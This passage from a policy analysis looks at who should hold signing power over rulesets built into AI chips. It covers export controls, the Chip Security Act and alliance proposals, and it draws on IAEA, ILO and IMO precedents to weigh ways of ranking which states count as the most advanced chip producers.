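Countries without AI chips would be affected indirectly. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, they typically choose between running limited models on ordinary servers and sending their data to foreign providers. Many rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. A rule that prevented developers from training or releasing such models would not apply to any chips in these countries, but it could take away their main route to AI systems of their own.

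Cheaper computing may reduce this dependence. The cost of running a model as capable as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that a country that can cheaply use somebody else's model has not gained the ability to train one, and may come to depend on a foreign service instead of foreign hardware.

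Not all of these claims support equal shares. If states had votes in proportion to their share of the chips covered by the rules, the United States would have about 75% of the votes and countries without chips would have none. If each state had one share, countries without AI chips could outvote the United States on rules for most of the world's supply. A reserved list based on production fits neither principle. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan together host at most about a tenth of the computing power, yet they could receive shares while countries hosting just as many chips did not.

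The best argument for giving everyone a say is that AI can affect people no matter where the chips are. A dangerous model trained in one country could harm people in another, and an overly strict rule could deny them useful services. This supports giving every population some influence, but it does not by itself support giving every government equal influence, since India has far more people to protect than a small island state.

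There is also a practical reason to include states that make no chips. Smugglers can move chips through their territory or hide them there. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors and that US authorities had broken up by December 2025. Producers would need help from other governments to find such networks, and in return those governments could ask for a share of the power to sign.

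### Whether elected shares would be enough

An agreement could include these states by letting them elect some of the approvers, as IAEA members elect part of the Board. The dispute of 1957 suggests that the agreement should put any regional quotas in writing. But quotas alone would not give the elected approvers much influence, because that depends on how many approvers must sign.

Suppose five producers hold reserved shares and four other states hold elected ones. If a rule change needs five signatures, the producers can make it by themselves. If it needs six, they need one elected approver and can look for the one easiest to persuade. If it needs eight, they need at least three of the four elected approvers, but any two approvers can then block a change. On the IAEA Board, by contrast, elected members hold 22 of the 35 votes, so the designated members cannot win a vote alone when everyone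 takes part.

Rotation would be a bigger problem than it is on the IAEA Board. Aarne and Petrie expect a larger group of approvers to take longer to agree on new rules, which matters when the technology changes quickly. The number of shares would therefore probably stay small. If 150 states took equal turns at four elected shares with two-year terms, each would wait 75 years between terms. Nearly all of them would have to rely on other states to represent them, and a state that voted for its region's approver could not be sure how that approver would sign.

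The producers would give up less by offering observer places. States without a share could read draft rules, question the engineers and speak before the approvers signed. This would help them detect rules aimed at them, but they could not block those rules. The places offered to Ghana and Tunisia had the same problem.

### One signature for many smaller states

Aarne and Petrie propose instead that smaller states act together as one approver. In their basic design, each approver is a major state or bloc with a veto over changes, and they worry that smaller states would have little reason to cooperate with such a system.

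They do not explain how the bloc would decide when to sign, but a joint key could work. Each of 150 states could hold one fragment, and any 76 together could produce the bloc's signature. Every member would then have a permanent part in the decision, without having to win an election or wait for a turn. New members could join the bloc without any change to the chips.

This would give smaller states much more protection than a few elected shares. The producers could not pass a new rule unless a majority of the bloc consented, which largely answers India's warning about domination. It would not answer Denmark's objection to groups of unequal status, because the United States would have its own signature while the smaller states shared one. A country could also be outvoted inside the bloc and still be bound by the rule.

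The bloc might struggle to act together. In 1982, the IAEA Board's chair reported that opinions had differed "sometimes even within a single group" during five years of talks about elected seats. A country with large data centres may want permissive rules, while a neighbour without chips may care more about preventing accidents. Producers could also offer a leading member of the bloc its own reserved share. India supported other states' claims in 1961 despite having a designated seat, but a member with its own veto would need the bloc's veto less.

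A veto also protects existing rules, whether or not they are fair. The African states of 1957 needed to change an allocation, and the power to block amendments would not have won them a seat. A collective approver would therefore need to approve the first ruleset as well as later changes. Otherwise the producers could write the initial rules to suit themselves and then refuse to revise them.

Aarne and Petrie would let a majority or some other fraction of the approvers extend the current ruleset when they cannot all agree on a new one. This prevents one approver from shutting down every chip, but it also prevents the bloc from forcing a renegotiation by withholding its signature. If there were three approvers and an extension needed two signatures, the two major powers could extend the old rules without the bloc, or they could together refuse to extend them and make demands of the bloc.

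If every extension required the bloc's signature, the bloc would have real leverage. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome this as a way to get a fairer distribution of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. But the bloc could then let the rules expire and stop the chips. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power between them, so they would have the most to lose and would be unlikely to accept the arrangement without a way to keep their own chips running.

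## The case for control by a smaller group

Giving a bloc of smaller states a veto would require the United States and China to give up power they already largely hold. Several proposals avoid this problem by leaving most governments out of the decision, at least at first. They would give control to the United States alone, to the United States and the allies that supply chip technology, or to the United States and China. None specifies in detail who would sign a chip's ruleset, but each implies an answer.

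### The United States acting alone

The United States already regulates AI chips far beyond its borders through export law. Its most recent rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company now needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to firms from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

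The rule defines "significant" by total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800, and the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres networked to work as a single unit count together.

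The rule also covers transfers and changes of use after a chip's sale, even if the current holder had no part in the original export. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

Export law binds companies but does not change what a chip can do. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would also require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. One method is to send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres away.

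The bill would not necessarily make chips do this. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to impose a requirement and lets it choose between several mechanisms, including periodic audits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming could move chips beforehand.

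The American chip industry's trade association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

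In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for adding the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

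On 30 November, without waiting for a legal requirement, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

Speed is the best argument for leaving control with one government. The Commerce Department filed the November rule for public inspection on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday, with 60 days for comments afterwards. By contrast, the IAEA approved an enlargement of its Board in 1999 that is still not in force.

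Sole control would also need less new technology. An H100 already runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the US government could order Nvidia to sign only government-approved rulesets. Chips would still need hardware to enforce those rules, but nobody would have to build a system that checks signatures from several governments.

But a government that can tighten rules quickly can also reverse them quickly. In January 2025 the United States issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. It announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved customers in China, as *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) recounts. The Commerce Department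 had presumed that it would refuse licences for such exports, but from 15 January 2026 it reviewed them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The new rule, published in the Federal Register, required an independent laboratory to test every shipment.

By November 2026, members of both parties wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) describes documents showing that the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills attached to the defence package, would ban sales of Nvidia's next-generation Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

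So far, these reversals have mostly affected who could buy or rent chips. If the United States held the only key, a policy change in Washington could also alter what chips already running in Brazil or Japan were allowed to compute.

Large-scale smuggling also undermines US export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This supports building rules into the chip, because a smuggled chip would still carry them, though it doesn't support letting one country write those rules.

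### China and the suspicion of backdoors

China's response to Nvidia's H20 chip gives some evidence of how other governments would react to a key held by one state. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or let anyone control them remotely.

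The regulator published no proof, and China also had a commercial reason to cast doubt on the H20, because it wants customers for its own chips. The episode therefore can't show that distrust alone would stop China from buying. But China objected to a hidden control even though Nvidia said there was none and no US law required one. A ruleset that only the United States could change would be the kind of control the regulator said it feared.

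Publishing the firmware would help only partly. Chinese engineers could inspect it and confirm that it did nothing beyond the agreed rules, but they could not stop the United States from signing a different version the next month. Requiring a second signature would address that fear in a way that a promise from Nvidia or an audit of the current version could not.

China has also objected to controls that are entirely public. In July 2026, when members of Congress moved to add the three chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

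### A club of allied producers

The United States depends on allied suppliers even when it sets the rules by itself. The MATCH Act, the third bill in the defence package, would restrict what ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell and service in China. It would give partner countries 150 days to align their export controls. Advocates of a club want these countries to agree on common rules instead.

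Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the most detailed plan. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which countries could import the best AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of advanced AI. Belfield argues that only a small group of countries would need to take an active part, because the companies that dominate the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chain have one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

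The agreement would start with a register of chips, which could work with reports from only six companies. Later, members would require security features in the hardware. One feature, similar to the chip keys discussed here, would let a large training run begin only after several parties had signed for it. Belfield compares this to distributing a veto. Another would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving signed permission.

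Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies build advanced AI together in a public-private partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter aircraft programme. The United States leads that programme, and partner countries fall into three tiers that reflect how much they pay. A partner's tier determines how much technology it receives and how early it gets aircraft. If a chip club divided signing power in the same way, members that paid more would have more of it, whereas the IAEA Statute reserves seats for technologically advanced states.

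Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", offers more to countries that make no chips. As summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the proposal would have members regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits broadly, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. A country without chip production could gain by joining, but access to the benefits would not by itself give it a say over the rules.

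The best argument for a club is that its members already control the chip supply and trust each other more than they trust China. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, notes that clubs such as the G7 can often set policy faster because their members broadly agree beforehand. Trust matters even more for chip keys than for ordinary diplomacy, because approvers would have to share information about hardware weaknesses that a hostile member could exploit.

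The United States launched a grouping with a similar membership, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the founding declaration with it. The Netherlands attended the first meeting without signing. Taiwan, whose legal status complicates its membership of any such body, took part as a guest. The founding signatories therefore did not include the homes of the two companies that are hardest to replace, ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan.

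Membership also does not appear to protect a state from American decisions. Singapore was a founding signatory, and eleven months later the United States put it on the list of five countries that need licences because of the risk of diversion. A group in which one member can regulate the others has much the same weakness as control by the United States alone. Separate keys could correct this only if the United States could not change the ruleset without its partners' signatures.

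The club's main weakness is that it leaves out China, which makes its own chips. Hatz reviews studies of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. In one of these studies, Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the rejection to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

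Belfield acknowledges that China could see the agreement as antagonistic, and that other states could resent a division between those allowed to have a technology and those denied it. He names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large importers that might object. He replies that export controls already shut China out and would continue with support from both American parties, whereas his agreement would at least give China a way back in. The decision a year later to allow H200 sales suggests that the controls were less settled than he assumed.

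He also judged in 2024 that China was years if not decades from a complete domestic supply chain. Even if he was right, Chinese firms have stayed close behind without one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused AI development on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A club whose strict rules slowed its members could lose its lead in that time.

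### The United States and China first

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, start with the two countries that the club would keep apart. Their draft agreement aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task, until it can be done safely. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, used about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep computing power equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

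An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could admit others, and Scher and colleagues expect these might include states "with significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands and Taiwan would have a good claim to membership based on such leverage. The proposal could therefore lead to something like seats for chip producers, but only at the invitation of existing members. The IAEA Statute, by contrast, obliges the Board to fill its designated seats every year.

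Scher and colleagues want changes to the rules to require the agreement of only a few parties, because the rules would need regular revision. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^23 two years later, and the original limit would allow a much more capable model. Two governments could lower the limit faster than nine could, if they were willing to talk to each other.

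The chips would not enforce these limits at first, so inspectors would have continuing physical access to them while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms. Once such mechanisms existed, it would be natural to require both council members to sign any change to the ruleset. This would protect each from rules written by the other alone, a protection China would not get from American control or an allied club. No other pair of states could bring as much of the world's AI computing power under common rules.

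Having only two approvers would cause a problem when rules expire. Aarne and Petrie propose resolving deadlock by letting a majority extend the current ruleset, but a majority of two requires both governments. Either one could therefore stop every chip by refusing to sign. If the agreement instead let one government extend the rules alone, the chips would keep running, but whichever government preferred the old rules could keep them indefinitely.

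Political will is the larger obstacle, and Scher and colleagues concede that it does not yet exist. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi when the two presidents met in September 2026. Ten weeks later, Congress was close to tightening AI export controls. Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese project to build advanced AI as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of the risk of espionage. Sharing the power to sign a ruleset would expose much less, since neither side would have to show the other its models. The last step in Belfield's own plan is to reach agreements with adversaries.

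Other states would also have to comply. Without worldwide enforcement, Scher and colleagues expect that the next developer would catch up within a couple of years. They think most governments would join because of the two powers' influence, and suggest offering access to AI infrastructure as a reward and using sanctions as a last resort. A university in Kenya with 17 H100s would then have to move them to a monitored facility under rules that its government had no part in making. States asked to accept the limits first and wait for a place on the council would have reason to want the terms of admission in writing, given what happened to the IAEA's unwritten promise in 1957.

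### Criticisms of the IAEA analogy

Advocates of a small group can also argue that the IAEA is the wrong model. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to advise on AI, and collects the usual objections. Several affect who should govern, though not all of these favour fewer states.

Private companies develop most advanced AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology when they founded the IAEA. If companies matter most, the governments that can regulate them have most of the practical power. Five of the six companies whose reports could start Belfield's register are American, and the sixth is TSMC. This concentration suggests that a small group would be effective, but it gives other countries no reason to regard the group's decisions as legitimate.

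AI also differs from nuclear weapons in being a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy. This counts against control by a small group, because rules for AI chips could affect almost everyone. Belfield would answer that the rules should cover only the largest systems, which at most ten companies can build. That answer fits his plan better than the draft by Scher and colleagues, whose limits would apply to anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips.

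Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made the nuclear threat obvious before governments negotiated the IAEA, while experts still disagree about the threat from AI. A few worried governments could act sooner than a large conference. However, they would need to be the ones with the chips, and in the United States and China concern about AI competes with the wish to stay ahead.

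Wasil's main criticism is that the IAEA cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the United Nations Security Council, where the great powers decide how to respond. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and Russia used its position on the Security Council to shield Syria from stricter penalties over chemical weapons. If powerful states can leave agreements or block enforcement, a broad board might add delay without adding much control.

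The IAEA's weakness in enforcement is a poor reason to keep other states out of chip governance. The Iran deal weakened but did not collapse when the United States left, because other countries continued to support it. If one country left a two-member agreement, there would be no other members to keep it going. Chips that enforce their own rules would also need the Security Council less often than nuclear inspectors do, since a data centre could not bypass a ruleset the way a government can ignore a resolution. More reliable enforcement would give every country a greater stake in who can change the rules.

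## Can "most advanced" be measured?

An agreement that reserves key shares for chip producers needs a way to decide which states qualify. The IAEA's Board has made a similar decision every year since 1957, but the members have never agreed on how it should do so. The Statute does not define "most advanced". Several governments have tried to replace the phrase with measurable criteria, often using a formula that would have helped their own country.

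### Proposals from 1956 to 1983

Egypt asked for proof in 1956 but did not get it. The Statute requires the Board to choose the most advanced members, but it does not require candidates to submit evidence or the Board to publish its reasons.

In 1969 Belgium suggested three grounds for a seat, some easier to check than others. Power capacity is measured in megawatts. The fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to disposing of spent fuel, has no common unit. Almost any country with a research institute could claim the third ground, a broader contribution to nuclear technology. The fuel-cycle ground would have suited Belgium, which hosted a European plant at Mol for reprocessing spent fuel.

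Pakistan offered a much simpler test. Mayhew quotes its argument that if permanent seats had to exist, only the nuclear-weapon states could claim them. This test needed no formula because only five countries qualified, but it would have rewarded the activity that the Agency was trying to contain, and it found little support. In a paper attached to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995), Carlito Aleta of the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute conceded that building nuclear weapons takes great technical skill, but argued that it should not count because the Agency deals with peaceful uses.

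In 1977 the United States wanted to count financial support, which is easy to measure. But the IAEA sets members' regular contributions largely by national wealth, so a rich state with no nuclear industry would rank high. By 1983 the United States had dropped this factor from its argument.

In February 1982, Sweden told the Board that its nuclear programme already entitled it to a designated seat. It did not suggest a formula, but said the Board should apply the rule "as it stood, not in accordance with tradition", according to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1982). At the same meeting, Zambia pointed out that several African countries were important suppliers of source materials. Both claims had some basis in the Statute, but it offers no way to compare Sweden's reactors with the uranium that African countries supplied.

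In June 1982, Spain proposed to avoid such comparisons by ranking members only on nuclear generating capacity. Under its formula, reprinted in IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.2 of the Statute* (1983), the Board would designate the members in each area with the greatest capacity at the end of the previous year, using figures that the Agency had verified. Each area could have at most one designated seat plus its number of members divided by an agreed factor of four or more. With a factor of four, the limit for an area of 23 members would be 1 + 5.75, which rounds to seven seats.

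Spain expected 20 members to qualify for designation in 1983 and 23 by 1987. The formula set the number of elected seats by dividing the remaining members by the same factor. The Agency had 111 members in 1983, so a quarter of the remaining 91 would have given about 23 elected seats. With the 20 designated seats, the Board would have grown from 34 seats to 43.

Spain was one of the countries with power reactors but no regular designated seat, and it was open about its own interest. It complained that the existing rule could not deal with several equally advanced Western European countries. Its 1985 version fixed the number of designated seats at 20 and gave Western Europe seven of them.

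Generating capacity is probably the best single measure proposed, since it is public and hard to fake. However, it doesn't distinguish a country that buys a reactor abroad from one that designs its own, and it covers only electricity. Australia would have had no claim under this measure. Spain's formula merged Australia's area with the Far East, where Australia would have competed with Japan.

The measure would also change the present Board substantially. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023 and the Netherlands has only one small reactor, yet both held designated seats in 2025–26, while South Korea, with more than twenty reactors, did not. A ranking by uranium enrichment capacity would favour Germany and the Netherlands, which have large enrichment plants, over South Korea, which has none.

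### Adding up several factors

The working group of 1988 tried single factors more systematically. Mayhew lists its six models for dividing seats among the areas:

- the number of member states in each area
- population
- the level of nuclear power development
- nuclear research capability
- the production of source materials
- assessed financial contributions

States would presumably have preferred the measures that favoured them. Population favours Asia, uranium favours Canada, Australia and parts of Africa, and financial contributions favour North America, Western Europe and Japan. The group concluded that its analysis showed the "futility of adopting any single factor as the 'touchstone'" for an ideal Board.

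The usual alternative is to score several factors and add up the scores. Bertrand Goldschmidt, Wolf Häfele and Walter Marshall made such an assessment in 1977. They were nuclear scientists from France, West Germany and the United Kingdom, which all held designated seats. Three other experts, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, extended the assessment in 1989, and Belgium circulated their version in 1995.

| Item | Weight |
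|---|---|
| Nuclear energy production and industrial capability | 7 |
| Fuel cycle | 7 |
| Nuclear safety and radiation protection | 5 |
| Nuclear research | 5 |
| Contribution to international collaboration | 3 |
| Other nuclear applications | 3 |
| Production of natural uranium | 1 |

An assessor gives a country a mark of up to 7 for each item, multiplies each mark by the item's weight, and adds the results. The weights sum to 31, so the maximum score is 217. A country that only mined uranium could score at most 7, about 3% of the maximum, although producing source materials is the only activity the Statute names.

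The weights can decide which country ranks first. Suppose neither country A nor country B mines uranium. A gets 7 marks for each of the two most heavily weighted items and 3 for each of the next four, while B gets 4 for each of the first two and 5 for each of the other four. B leads by 28 marks to 26 without weights, but A leads by 146 to 136 with the 1989 weights.

Aamodt, Binner and Böhm advised assessors to treat countries with only minor differences in their totals as equal. They did not define "minor", and the totals cannot settle which of two tied countries should get the last seat on the Board. They had also taken into account suggestions from countries competing for designation, so some candidates had helped to design the method used to assess them.

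A consultative group discussed this scheme and Aleta's thirteen criteria in 1995 but did not agree on any of them. Many of Aleta's indicators, such as nuclear workers per million people, adjusted for a country's size. Aleta had also proposed that a country that broke international nuclear agreements should not count as advanced. The group decided that the Board should, for the time being, continue to designate members in alphabetical order, which avoids showing how they rank.

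The group's chair, Ambassador Ok of Turkey, thought the Agency's staff should stay out of what she called "a highly political task". She thought the governments that had raised the issue were less worried about the criteria than about how the Board applied them. South Korea's delegate confirmed this in the Board's debate that September, recorded in an addendum to the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1995). The delegate complained that vested interests influenced designation and asked for objective criteria and a more transparent process.

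South Korea had an obvious interest in such criteria. But one suggestion before the consultative group would have settled its claim without them, by raising the number of "most advanced" members from ten to twelve, with an informal agreement that the new seats would go to South Korea and Ukraine. China had entered in much the same way in 1984, when the members created a seat for a country that everyone already agreed should have one.

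### The indicators of 1997

The Board agreed in June 1995 that a group of experts, open to all members, should study the criteria for designation. Two Japanese ambassadors led the work in turn. The resulting list, printed in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), has seven headings.

| Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Number of power reactors, their capacity (in total and per person), share of electricity and operating experience; research and advanced reactors; ability to design, build, upgrade and dismantle reactors and to make major components; technology transfers |
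| Source material and fuel cycle | Production of uranium and other nuclear materials; exploration; technology for low-grade ore; conversion and enrichment capacity; output of fuel, moderators and heavy water; reprocessing and plutonium recycling; waste treatment and storage |
| Radiation protection and safety | Independent regulator; adherence to conventions and IAEA standards; monitoring; staff training |
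| Research and development | Published papers; budget, also as a share of national product; researchers with doctorates; patents; university work; an internationally recognised programme |
| Nuclear applications | Production and use of radioisotopes; uses in medicine, food irradiation, agriculture, hydrology, geology, environmental monitoring and industry |
| International collaboration | Training courses, trainees received and experts supplied; financial contributions to the IAEA (disputed) |
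| Safeguards and non-proliferation (disputed) | Membership of the NPT and of nuclear-weapon-free zones; comprehensive safeguards agreement; adherence to export guidelines; commitment to peaceful uses and to nuclear disarmament |

The experts marked each indicator by how easily an assessor could use it. Some indicators are quantities, such as enrichment capacity, while others need a yes-or-no answer or a grade, such as whether a country has an independent regulator. The experts thought the two commitments under the last heading would be hard to evaluate at all.

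The disputed items would have counted against some sitting members. India, for example, has never joined the NPT. The five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises would do badly on the indicator for comprehensive safeguards agreements, because the treaty does not require them to conclude one.

The Board's chair reported "a fair measure of support" for the criteria and indicators but no agreement on their weights. The report gives no reason for the difference, but the breadth of the list may explain it. The list includes something that favors nearly every candidate, and without weights it is compatible with almost any ranking. A government therefore risked little by accepting the list but could have lost a seat by accepting a set of weights.

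Even the choice of indicators implicitly gives some areas more weight than others. Five indicators concern only power plants, so counting each indicator equally would give reactors more influence than safety. Total capacity favours large countries, while capacity per person favours small ones such as Sweden. Egypt asked for eight more indicators under a new heading for fuel-cycle research facilities, such as pilot units and testing laboratories that a country could have without a commercial fuel industry.

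The chair doubted that agreement on weights was necessary or even possible. He proposed that the Board treat the list as guidelines, within a larger package on its size and areas. The package would also have abolished the worldwide group of "most advanced" members and given each area a fixed number of designated seats. The Board would then have had to compare France only with its neighbours, not with Japan.

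In the Board's June 1997 debate, recorded in an addendum to the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997), China opposed using the list even as guidelines because members had not reached consensus on it. The European Union, speaking also for nine associated countries, supported the package only as a whole, but the African Group and the Middle East and South Asia group wanted to deal with its parts separately, and the package failed.

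### How the ILO and the IMO choose

Two other international organisations reserve places for important states, and each has found a different way to handle disputes over who they are.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, brings together governments, employers and workers to set labour standards. Its constitution originally reserved eight of the twelve government seats on its Governing Body for states "of chief industrial importance". The committee that drew up the first list compared countries on measures such as industrial workforce, engine power, railways and merchant shipping. It used totals for some of these and figures relative to population or territory for others.

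The list left out India, which protested. India had very many industrial workers, but it looked much less industrial when the committee divided the figures by population. In 1922 the Council of the League of Nations, which had authority to settle such disputes, included India among the eight. Canada also gained a place and Switzerland lost one. The same choice between totals and proportions reappeared in the IAEA's list 75 years later.

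States of chief industrial importance now hold ten of the ILO's 28 regular government seats. The Governing Body decides which states qualify, but an impartial committee must first consider the question, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's full conference. Sweden and South Korea had no such right of appeal at the IAEA. An appeal gives the final decision to a body in which every member has a vote, though it cannot make the criterion precise.

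In 1986 the ILO's members adopted an amendment that would abolish the reserved seats. It takes effect only if two-thirds of the members ratify it, including at least five of the ten states that hold those seats. By 2025, fewer than five of the ten had done so. The seats therefore remain, although the ILO has revised the list of states that hold them.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which regulates shipping, elects its Council every two years. Bechhoefer and Stein compared the council planned for this organization, which then had a different name, with the IAEA Board. The Council now has ten members with the largest interest in providing international shipping services, ten others with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and twenty more with special interests in shipping or navigation, chosen to represent all the main regions. Governments put themselves forward in a category,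 and the whole membership votes.

Voters can consider shipping statistics, but they don't have to follow them. Russia lost its place among the shipping states in 2023, more because of its invasion of Ukraine than because of the size of its fleet. Under the IMO's method, governments don't need to agree on weights because each applies its own. The method would give chip producers much less security than a designated seat does, since the other states could vote them out.

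### Ranking chip producers in 2026

Regulators like to target computing power partly because they can count it. Ansari notes that the number of operations a chip performs gives a measurable, if rough, indication of what an AI system can do. But a country's contribution to making the chip has no comparable unit. Lithography machines and memory stacks are both essential, for example, but there is no fixed ratio for converting one into the other.

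Market shares give some idea of who leads each step. ASML of the Netherlands still has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet machines. By estimates for late 2025, TSMC earned about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and Samsung about 7%. South Korea's two memory companies sold roughly four-fifths of all high-bandwidth memory, and Micron of the United States sold nearly all the rest. American companies, led by Nvidia, design most AI processors, and Chinese companies such as Huawei design a much smaller share.

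These shares measure different things, so ranking the states is simpler. The following table assigns each company to the state where it is headquartered. It counts fabrication as leading-edge only if the plant uses extreme ultraviolet light, and ranks fabricators mainly by the chips they make for other companies. First place earns three points, second place two and third place one.

| Step | First (3 points) | Second (2 points) | Third (1 point) |
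|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | United States | China | No clear third |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | South Korea | United States |
| Lithography equipment | Netherlands | Japan | China |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | United States | China |

Some of these places are weak evidence that a country is advanced. Japan's Nikon and Canon make only older types of lithography machine, and China's companies are far behind in both lithography and memory.

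The simplest way to combine the ranks is to give every step the same weight. Another way is to give more weight to the steps that are hardest to replace. With weights like those of 1989, fabrication and lithography might count for 7 each, design for 5 and memory for 3.

| State | Equal weights | Weighted by difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 28 |
| South Korea | 5 | 23 |
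| China | 4 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 3 | 21 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 21 |
| Japan | 2 | 14 |

If the agreement reserved four shares, equal weights would give one each to the United States, South Korea and China, and Taiwan and the Netherlands would tie for the fourth. The other weights would give shares to both Taiwan and the Netherlands and exclude China by a single point. Aamodt, Binner and Böhm would presumably have called that difference minor.

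With five reserved shares, the same five states would qualify under both sets of weights, and only Japan would be left out. Japan would overtake China only if the weight for lithography were more than twice the weight for design plus the weight for memory. Reserving slightly more shares can therefore remove the need to argue over weights, but each extra share gives one more state part of the power to sign.

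The definition of each step can matter more than its weight. If lithography meant only extreme ultraviolet machines, Japan would have no points, and China's weighted total would fall from 20 to 13. If the list included photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines expose, Japan would gain three points for ranking first, which would put it ahead of Taiwan and the Netherlands if all steps had equal weights.

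The definition of fabrication has the largest effect. China's main chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet machines. If every plant that makes AI processors counted, China would probably come second to Taiwan, South Korea would fall to third, and the United States would drop out of the top three. China would then have 6 points with equal weights and 34 with the other weights, the highest total in both cases.

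A country that led none of the four steps would top the list because it took part in all of them. That ranking would be absurd as a measure of who is most advanced, but reasonable as a measure of who could leave an agreement and manage with weaker chips made at home. Negotiators would have to decide which quality to reward before arguing about weights.

A treaty's definition of "most advanced" would also have to stay up to date. Ansari criticises the European Union's AI Act for a similar weakness. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. It allows this threshold to be changed but has no formula for adjusting it automatically. The computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A treaty could define leading-edge plants as those using the two newest generations of technology in mass production, so that the definition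 would change as the industry advances.

### Where a factory is and who owns it

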